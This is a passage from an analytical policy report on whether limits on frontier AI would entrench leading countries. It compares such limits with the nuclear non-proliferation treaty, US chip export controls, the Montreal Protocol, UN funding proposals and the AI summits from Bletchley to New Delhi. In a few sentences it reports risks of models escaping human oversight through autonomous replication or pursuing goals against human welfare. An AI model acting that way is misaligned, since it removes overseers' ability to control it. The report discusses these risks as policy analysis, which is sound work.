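|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Cap of 110 on everyone | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Cap of 110, and only the leader gets a licence to pass 70 | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| No cap, and only the leader gets a licence to pass 70 | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Freeze at today's levels | 100 | 60 | 40 |
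| Both countries slow to 5 points a year | 125 | 85 | 40 |

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, was objecting to a freeze when he told NPR that whoever had the strongest model on the day would dominate the market. He put his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze would preserve that distance. A cap at the level of today's leaders would let his institute catch up in roughly six months, if it kept up its pace. (Bellamy works for a developer with a government behind it, but he was not speaking for that government.)

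An equal slowdown keeps the gap at 40 points but leaves the follower worse off, because it needs longer to reach the leader's current level. Covering 40 points takes four years at 10 points a year and eight years at 5.

Real progress is unlikely to be so regular. If each country instead gained 10% a year, because better AI helps to build better AI, the gap without a rule would grow from 40 points to about 64 in five years. With a cap of 110, the gap would shrink to about 13 over the same period and close a little over a year later. But followers learn a lot by copying, so the follower might slow down once the leader stopped producing anything new to copy. Even with equal scores, the two might not compete equally, because a leader barred from improving its model can still spend its money on data centres and customers, which is part of Frosst's complaint.

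### The country that only buys models

Most developing countries buy or download other people's models, so their position differs from both the leader's and the follower's. They care about the best score available, which after five years would be 150 with no rule and 110 under a cap of 110. Any cap that holds the leader back lowers the score of the best model these countries can get.

Benin, for example, would be 40 points worse off under either the cap that treats everyone alike or the one that shuts out the follower, so this loss has nothing to do with entrenchment. The equal cap would at least give Benin two sellers with equally good models, which might bring prices down. Benin also might not have benefited from all of the 40 points, since the UN's Scientific Panel found that access creates no value until clinics and ministries can use a model.

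Whether a cap preserved the leaders' advantage would depend largely on how long it lasted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that broad restrictions forgo some of AI's benefits, and that most proposals for limiting development therefore expect the agreement to end eventually. A temporary cap would mean a delay for a country that buys AI rather than developing it, and its government would have good reason to want a say in when the delay ended.

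Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four types. They place India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among states that seek technological and regulatory autonomy. Most African Union members put development first, South-East Asian countries balance competing sets of rules, and Pacific and Caribbean island states rely on outside frameworks. Countries like the followers in the example are mostly in the first group. This suggests that the strict entrenchment argument, that limits would stop latecomers from building frontier AI, directly concerns only a handful of governments. For the other hundred or so, the serious drawback of a limit is a less capable product.

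### Which designs entrench a gap

A fixed ceiling on capability that applies to everyone narrows the gap between the leader and other developers, because the leader reaches it first and the others can then catch up. Freezes and equal slowdowns preserve the gap. Rules about who may build, such as discretionary licences or exclusive chip sales, can preserve or widen it. Even a ceiling can entrench the leader's advantage if the leader may keep a model that already exceeds it, so how the rules treat existing models would matter as much as where the ceiling is set.

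The proposals of 2026 asked for different things. The red-lines campaign wanted ceilings on a few dangerous abilities, which on this reasoning should trouble followers least, although its organisers also wanted national licensing. The American executives asked for a slower pace, and Amodei also asked for the chip controls. Someone who heard about all these proposals in the same month could easily have taken them for a single agenda.

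Money could solve part of the licensing problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) borrows the UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but the richer ones do more. It also cites the technical assistance that the World Trade Organization gives to poorer members. Rich countries could, for instance, pay for a latecomer's safety tests. A higher ceiling for latecomers would make much less sense. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Accra as in Seattle, and developers would have a reason to move to the countries with the higher ceiling.

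### Whether catastrophe displaces present harms

Other critics care less about which country is ahead and object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, complain that people often present AI's risks as science fiction, although harm from predictive policing, facial recognition and AI-enabled violence against women is widely documented. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, gives a smaller example. Many Tuareg people use a single name, which an AI system built for Western names may reject as invalid. The article calls on readers to confront such exclusion before threats to humanity's future.

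There is little evidence for the objection's factual claim that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out concern about present harms. Iluobe and Selvan found that African strategies and speeches give far more space to present harms than to loss of control over advanced AI, so if either concern was crowded out there, it was catastrophic risk. Bąk, Sarin and Mak make a similar point about Asia and the Pacific in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026). They say policymakers there are so busy keeping pace with foreign technology that they have barely discussed catastrophic risk. The objection is more plausible for summit agendas and the budgets of Northern foundations, where catastrophic risk may still displace present harms.

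The critics generally do not reject limits. Venturini and Meira want governments to prohibit or suspend systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, asked the UN for red lines on AI development and deployment, according to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026). CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* describes these red lines as covering applications incompatible with human rights, democracy and social well-being, so most of them are prohibitions on particular uses. *AI Governance from the South*, by the Indian group IT for Change, faults current approaches for looking only at harmful uses and proposes red lines for the conditions under which companies produce AI.

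The standard reply to the displacement objection is that a catastrophe would not stay in the North. If someone used a frontier model to design a pathogen, the outbreak would also reach countries with few doctors and no vaccine factories, which would probably wait longest for treatment. An AI-assisted cyberattack is more likely to succeed against a power company with no security staff than against a bank in Frankfurt. Tombe and Kilungu argue more generally in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms, with limited infrastructure and little influence over the technology.

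*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this reply, though it bases the argument more on weak institutions than on weak hospitals. It defines "highly capable AI" as systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks, and it describes six dangers for developing countries. Five are larger versions of harms that critics of catastrophe talk already worry about: lost livelihoods, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation and the subordination of local cultures. The sixth is mass death, possibly even human extinction, if such a system pursued goals at odds with human welfare. If the same systems could cause all six, it is hard to say which of these concerns is displacing the others.

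At the end of 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. If a government blocks a foreign AI service, users can get around the block with a virtual private network, and the service's data centres may be in another country. A state that cannot control a model once it arrives has reason to want it controlled where it is built. This is a good argument for capability limits, but Abungu and colleagues do not propose any. They recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions of states to press the leading companies and Western governments.

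### Whether developing states could shape the limits

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some developing states have ways to act on catastrophic risk. They observe that nearly all research on the subject concerned the United States, China and Europe, and identify four ways in which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil might also influence it.

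One option for developing countries is to regulate the computers on their territory, because a country that hosts a computer capable of training a dangerous model can set conditions for its use. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and four of them were among the world's 500 fastest. The two leaders have since pulled far ahead in computing power, so this option is probably open only to a few countries with money and electricity to spare.

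Another proposal is to make advanced models more expensive to build by raising labour costs. Developers improve their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses ratings from people who compare answers, and they hire many of these people through contractors in developing countries. Host governments could raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support or tax the contractors. Better pay and support would also reduce the current exploitation of data workers. However, Abungu and colleagues concede that the leading companies might simply pay the higher costs. The companies might also move the work to a country with lower standards.

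Developing states could also regulate fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The 2023 paper's example is Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers fine-tuned an open model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI model rated the quality of its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's. The example is now old, and more targeted tests of such imitations showed a wider gap, but the method remains a cheap way for a follower to catch up. Abungu and two colleagues from the ILINA Program, with ties to Kenya's Strathmore University, would require anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models to assess the risks, report serious ones, and get approval before release if the risk was severe or very uncertain. Their proposal would place a licensing burden on latecomers, though developers with few resources would face less demanding assessments.

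Their remaining argument is about bargaining and rests on two precedents. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, India insisted that rich countries take on stricter duties because they had caused most of the problem and had more room to cut emissions. The final text says developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide cuts and only encourages developing countries to move in that direction. In 2001, after African governments argued that public health mattered more than patents, World Trade Organization members confirmed that states could license local manufacturers to make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent.

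Abungu and colleagues argue that in both cases, a story that developing countries told about their own needs changed an international rule. They suggest that if these countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, their governments might support weaker international rules, and might relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies. They add that if developing countries have to fight for a voice in the negotiations, the result will probably be "deep suspicion" and little support for whatever the others propose. Their warning, published in 2023, is close to the explanation that access-first priorities weakened support for limits, and it came before most of the events that it might explain.

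A warning that fits later events is not evidence that the mechanism operated. The two precedents also differ from AI. Rich countries wanted a climate agreement and already had a patent treaty, so developing countries could use their numbers to change the terms without having to persuade anyone that an agreement should exist. By December 2026 governments had not opened talks on a treaty limiting frontier AI, so developing countries had no terms to change.

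## Earlier technology controls, and proposals to trade limits for access

Developing countries have negotiated over dangerous technology before. Most of them gave up the option of building nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in return for promises that many now regard as broken. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to stop using a group of cheap and useful chemicals, and rich countries later paid much of the extra cost. Officials in developing countries could reasonably expect a proposal for limits on frontier AI to turn out like either of these treaties.

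### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Because that date has passed, no other country can qualify, and the rest can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

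Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states agree not to build or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear sites and materials. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires members able to share the technology to cooperate in doing so, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, a duty that in practice falls mainly on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

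The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds non-nuclear states more firmly than the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes. A non-nuclear state's obligation starts on the day it joins, and inspectors look for violations. The disarmament obligation requires only negotiations, with no deadline or inspectors. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five states still have nuclear weapons and China is building more. Frustration with this record was one reason many developing states backed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

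As early as 1965, India backed a General Assembly resolution asking for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Indian diplomats judged that the final text failed this test. It barred new countries from getting the bomb but left the five nuclear powers free to build more, so nearly all the restraint fell on states without nuclear weapons. When the Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4, India was among the 21 states that abstained, and it has never signed.

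The objection also suited India's government, which wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India exploded its own nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998.

Most developing countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the argument that it was unequal. Only five UN members are now outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The treaty still protected them from a neighbour's bomb, and few of them could have built one themselves. This history is good evidence that developing states resent unequal limits, but it gives little reason to think they refuse them.

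### Supplier groups outside the treaty

Many of the complaints about access concern decisions that governments made outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's 1974 nuclear device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The following year, the main exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences.

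Most countries that buy nuclear technology had no vote on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines. Since 1992 the group's members have generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, and they are especially reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has long complained that such restrictions go beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty and interfere with the rights to peaceful nuclear technology in its Article IV.

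The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a reasonable case for its controls, since the same enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing until inspectors uncovered its secret weapons programme in 1991. But the group weakened its case in 2008 when, after American lobbying, it exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities. This allowed a country that had rejected the treaty and tested weapons to buy reactors and fuel, although India did accept inspections of its civilian plants in return. A government that had renounced nuclear weapons forty years earlier might still conclude that a large market and good relations with Washington mattered more than keeping the rules.

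The same system also covered computers. In the 1980s the United States declined to sell India the Cray supercomputer that the Indian Institute of Science wanted, fearing its use in weapons research, and offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting. India set up a national computing centre in 1988 and had its own supercomputer by 1991. Indian officials therefore have a precedent for a foreign government restricting their country's access to computing power.

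### American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It later extended the requirement to other countries, partly because chips could reach China through them. By late 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration announced a much wider system, the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top tier and could import chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a default limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through the end of 2027. A government could double its limit by reaching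 a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, and companies that met American security conditions could get more.

None of the 134 members of the G77 was in the top tier, but neither were Poland, Portugal, Switzerland or Israel, so the tiers did not neatly separate North from South. The limit of 50,000 chips made little practical difference to most African countries, which had neither the electricity nor the money for that many. The rule mattered most to the few developing countries with large data-centre plans, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

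This is close to the invented case of a licence that only the leader can get, except that the rule rationed followers instead of banning them. It did not limit what an American company could train at home, but it would have restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said, among other reasons, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. This objection, from the government that had created the tiers, was close to the one India made in 1968.

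The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes the rule that replaced it on 19 November 2026. The new rule drops the tiers and the control on model weights, but suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates unless only preapproved entities take part. All six countries belong to the G77. The US government chose the first five because of the risk that chips would be diverted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

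Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States qualify for an exception. An American cloud company in Jakarta can therefore receive chips without a licence, subject to reporting, while its Indonesian competitor needs one. An Indonesian official worried about dependence would notice this difference more than the abolition of the tiers.

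The new rule also covers rented computing power. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip capacity. This is roughly the capacity of 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. If a data centre won't provide enough information about who owns its customers, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence. The embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest, such as the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti.

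The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says its remote-access controls are meant to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, and that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology. Both aims are compatible with extensive access, and most African and Latin American countries are on neither licence list. However, Washington can extend the licence requirement to more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Foreign governments can submit comments until 19 January 2027 but have no vote on the decision.

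None of these rules limits what AI may do, so a government can resent them and still support a ban on self-replicating AI. But it might expect an international ban to rely on chip licences, as some published proposals do, and it would then ask who issues them. Export controls could plausibly damage trust in capability limits in this way, though few officials have made the connection in public.

### What the Montreal Protocol offered

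In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries were to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year ten more years to comply, and let their use grow up to that level in the meantime.

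The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply but no dedicated funding. Some joined on those terms. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya followed that year. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people but very few refrigerators, stayed out. Both said they needed finance and technology to make refrigerators without CFCs. If they had built their industries on CFCs, their growth could have undone much of other countries' cuts.

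In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and agreed to a Multilateral Fund, which the United States had resisted until shortly before the meeting. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, and India, Indonesia and Pakistan in 1992. By 2009 every UN member belonged to the protocol.

The fund probably brought in China and India, which had asked for it and joined soon after getting it. But countries also had other reasons to join. The protocol included trade sanctions. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries too, so staying out became harder just as the money became available. The evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole also grew much stronger in those years. Kenya and Nigeria joined early, which shows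 that a delay alone was enough for some countries.

The fund's design addresses several of the complaints about the nuclear treaty. Rich members contribute according to the UN's scale for sharing costs. The money covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost to a factory of switching to another chemical. A committee of seven developing and seven other countries decides on projects. If it has to vote, either group can block a decision, so donors can't set the terms alone.

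The London amendments also made the obligations depend on each other. Developing countries have to phase out the chemicals, but under the amended text their ability to do so "will depend upon" the finance and technology transfer. Countries outside the protocol get nothing from the fund, and if a donor stops paying, recipients have a reason to stop complying. The fund has collected more than $4 billion since 1991.

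The unequal treatment was temporary, which probably matters most for trust. Rich countries stopped nearly all use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. But the nuclear treaty's separate classes of countries have lasted more than half a century, and nobody knows when they will end.

### AI schemes that offer access

Several published proposals would give countries without frontier AI a share of its benefits. Few follow the Montreal Protocol's model of paying countries to accept limits.

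*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever grew to a substantial fraction of the world economy. The scheme would share money but not the technology. Companies can make the promise easily because they would pay nothing today, but this also means it offers nothing to a health minister who needs a budget this year.

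O'Keefe's later *Chips for Peace* (2024) does combine benefits with limits. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civil nuclear technology. Indian diplomats might find that comparison less reassuring than American diplomats would, because members would again use control over supplies to put pressure on countries outside the group.

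The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one. One part would set up common evaluations of frontier models, and another would connect governance with equitable access and technical capacity. This resembles the Montreal Protocol more than most AI proposals do. But the evaluations would not restrain anyone until governments agreed on what happens to a model that fails.

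Proposals from the Global South itself tend to focus on AI's benefits. Danish (2026) wrote *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Danish asks the UN's experts to study how access to frontier models is changing and whether the world needs new ways to share AI's income. Danish also wants them to estimate how much value companies extract from developing countries' data, so that those countries can keep more of it. That would turn benefit-sharing from aid into payment for something these countries supply. The paper mentions guardrails against harm but does not suggest that countries accept limits in exchange for benefits.

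Other proposals ask little of the leaders in AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that countries pool computing resources and expertise, and cites a Brazilian plan supporting 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Pooling makes countries less dependent, but it will not produce a frontier model.

The table puts the schemes whose terms are clearest next to the two treaties and the UN's proposed fund.

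| Arrangement | Who pays | What recipients get | What it limits | Must recipients accept the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No fixed payer | Civil nuclear technology | The spread of nuclear weapons | Mostly, though India got an exemption |
| Montreal Protocol | Rich members, on a fixed scale | Conversion costs and technology | Ozone-depleting chemicals, for everyone | Yes |
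| *The Windfall Clause* | AI companies with enormous profits | Money | Nothing | No |
| *Chips for Peace* | Members that lead in AI | A share in AI's benefits | Members' frontier AI, through national rules | Members must |
| Global Fund for AI | Volunteers | Skills, computing power, data and models | Nothing | No |

### The UN's proposed fund

Governments themselves asked for the proposal in the last row. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital policy, the General Assembly requested "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The word "voluntary" ruled out a compulsory levy or fixed contributions like those under the Montreal Protocol before anyone had drafted a plan.

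Secretary-General Guterres answered in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). His report divides countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. A Global Fund for AI would start with the lowest level and help each country reach a minimum: some computing power, usable data, trained people, existing models to adapt and a national strategy. Once a country had these, development banks and private investors would find it easier to lend.

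The suggested starting size was $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a first group of countries up one level in two to four years. The UN counts 92 countries as least developed, landlocked developing or small-island states. If they shared the money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That would pay for a modest national AI centre but not for training a model near the frontier. Even $3 billion is only about 1% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025.

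Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, an idea he compared with the airline-ticket charge that has helped raise over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At the lower rate, it would take $10 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest an equivalent sum in AI. Companies could contribute computing credits or training instead of cash.

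Some grants would have conditions about the projects they fund. Like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the fund might release money in stages, as a country reached agreed milestones in building its AI capacity. For debt relief, the suggested milestones include training a set number of specialists. Gifts in kind are supposed to respect "shared normative commitments", which the report does not define. A country would not have to support any limit on frontier AI to get help, nor would a donor have to accept one.

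The fund could still help bring about a treaty on limits, though indirectly and slowly. Officials who can assess models can contribute more to negotiations about them, and Guterres lists participation in international rule-making as one purpose of the basic minimum. If officials ignore frontier risks mainly because they see no way to act on them, as Iluobe and Selvan suspect of African governments, training regulators might change that.

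No money appears to have been pledged to the fund by December 2026. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, the web page that tracks the request, lists only one milestone, the delivery of the report, and marks it as completed. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres asked for a global fund at the top of the suggested range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In a later opinion piece on GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, he still described the fund as something he had called for. In Geneva that July, the G77 asked governments to put the financing options into practice, so they evidently had not done so.

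A smaller UN fund gives some indication of how much donors are willing to give. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after the fund's first donations. That is less than 1% of the lowest target for the Global Fund for AI, and it covers digital infrastructure and open-source software as well as AI governance. Three of the twelve donors (Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the G77, so the donors are not all from the North.

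This is a bad time to ask governments for more money. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in official aid and a warning from Guterres in January that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse". Donors might hesitate to send money through the UN in that condition.

Donors are paying for AI access in other ways. The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion over two years, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Associated Press coverage. About $400 million is for education and about $400 million for health, with the rest split between farming and data in neglected languages. In November 2026 South Korea pledged $20 million to an Asian Development Bank trust fund for AI projects, as The Korea Times' *S. Korea pledges $20 mil. to ADB fund for AI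 projects* (2026) reported. This money may do more good than the proposed UN fund, which does not exist. But donors choose the projects, whereas recipients would have had seats on the UN fund's steering committee. Neither donor is reported to have asked for anything on frontier limits in return.

### How far the comparisons hold

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol works partly because frontier AI, like CFCs, comes from a small number of companies. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and after it decided in 1988 to stop production, a phase-out looked much more practical.

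CFCs had substitutes, though, and it is less clear whether restricted AI systems would. A factory in Pune could change its coolant and still sell refrigerators, and accountants could work out the extra cost. With AI, the availability of a substitute depends on what the limit covers. A clinic screening for eye disease does not need a model that can replicate itself or help design a weapon, so a red line limited to those capabilities would affect it little, and it could keep using its existing software. A general ceiling on capability might deny the same clinic some future treatment that nobody can describe yet, and no committee could calculate the incremental cost of that loss.

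Ozone limits were also easier to verify than AI limits would be. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. AI training leaves no chemical trace, so inspectors would have to examine data centres, chips and models, which is more intrusive and closer to nuclear inspection.

The most serious difference is that the Multilateral Fund paid countries to do without the dangerous product, whereas AI benefit-sharing usually gives them more of it. Nuclear cooperation had the same weakness, as Canada learned from India's 1974 test. The danger is slight at the scale of the UN's proposed fund, because a few hundred chips and a training programme won't produce a frontier model. It would be greater if a company handed over the weights of its best system, since the recipient could then remove the safeguards.

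A company can reduce this danger by offering access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer or a whole country. The safer ways of sharing AI therefore leave recipients more dependent, while the ways that would make them independent also spread any dangerous capability. The ozone negotiators didn't face this choice, because nobody could use a CFC-free refrigerator to damage the ozone layer. Sharing money, or models well below any dangerous threshold, avoids the worst of this problem, but developing countries that want to build frontier AI themselves would still feel they had received second best.

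Most developing countries have no frontier model to give up. A modest fund might therefore persuade many of them to sign a capability limit, but the leading powers have little reason to pay for their signatures. China and India could hold out in the ozone negotiations because their future refrigerators threatened other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer. Apart from China, no developing country has similar leverage over an agreement on frontier AI today, although the United Arab Emirates, India and perhaps Brazil could gain it if they build enough data centres.

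## How the AI summits moved from catastrophic risk to development

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international AI summits outside the UN, and each host chose the theme and the guests. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The declaration from the fourth, in New Delhi, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". India was the first host from the Global South, but this does not by itself show that developing countries caused the shift away from catastrophic risk.

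| Summit | Who backed the final text | Severe risk | Access to AI | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Warning of "catastrophic" harm | Welcome for capacity-building | No participating state |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU (leaders); 27 states and the EU (ministers) | Dangerous capabilities named, thresholds planned | Commitment to capacity-building | China and Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley |
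| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states | Praise for earlier safety work, no thresholds | First on the list of priorities | The United States and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN farming fund | Nothing | The main theme | Some of the countries attending |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twelve of the 28 states represented belong to the G77, if China is included. The other eleven are Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Rwanda was the only least developed country represented.

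In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), all 28 states recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify and understand these risks and "as appropriate act", which committed them to no specific action. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but offered no money.

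South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, which produced two texts. Leaders of ten states and the EU agreed on a short declaration (UK government, 2024). Singapore was the only developing country among them. A day later, ministers from 27 states, ten of them G77 members, and the EU issued a longer statement.

Governments came closest to capability limits at the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. Sixteen months later, the red-lines campaign's examples of capability limits covered nearly the same abilities.

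The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* overstated this plan, because the ministers had not agreed to prohibit models that crossed a threshold. Still, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed. Signing a non-binding statement commits a government to little, but one convinced that capability limits would keep latecomers behind would have had good reason to refuse. The ministers also committed to capacity-building and to narrowing the AI divide between countries.

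Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was a kind of capability limit, although each company chose its own thresholds.

### What the 118-country figure counts

The best-known complaint about these meetings is that most countries were absent. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI, found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of the seven non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined, while seven states took part in all of them. UNCTAD has since repeated the figure of 118.

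The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD's AI principles;
- the G20's AI principles;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a club of mostly rich democracies;
- a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies;
- the Bletchley declaration;
- the Seoul ministerial statement.

The list includes the G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have taken part in everything on it. This makes the second half of the finding less striking than it sounds. The figure of 118 is more informative, because the other items had longer lists of participants, which could have included more developing countries.

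The advisory body counted whether a state was a party to each initiative, so the figure does not measure influence. Rwanda counts as a participant because it attended Bletchley, whether or not its delegates influenced the text. The count does not distinguish states that declined an invitation from states that never received one. It also leaves out regional work, such as the African Union's AI strategy, and everything at the UN, where all 193 states have a seat. By 2024 they had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a General Assembly resolution on safe AI. The 118 states therefore had some say on AI, though not in the meetings where the leading powers discussed frontier models.

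In a May 2026 brief, the South Centre made a related complaint that the many high-level events on AI have contributed to a framework that marginalises many developing countries' priorities. It presented the New Delhi summit as the remedy. Neither this complaint nor the UN advisory body's was an objection to limits on frontier AI.

There is also a practical argument for a small summit. Frontier developers are in so few countries that a capability limit could work quite well even if only those countries signed it. But a government that had no part in writing a rule will probably be slower to enforce it, which would matter once frontier developers wanted to build data centres in its country.

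### The change of theme in Paris

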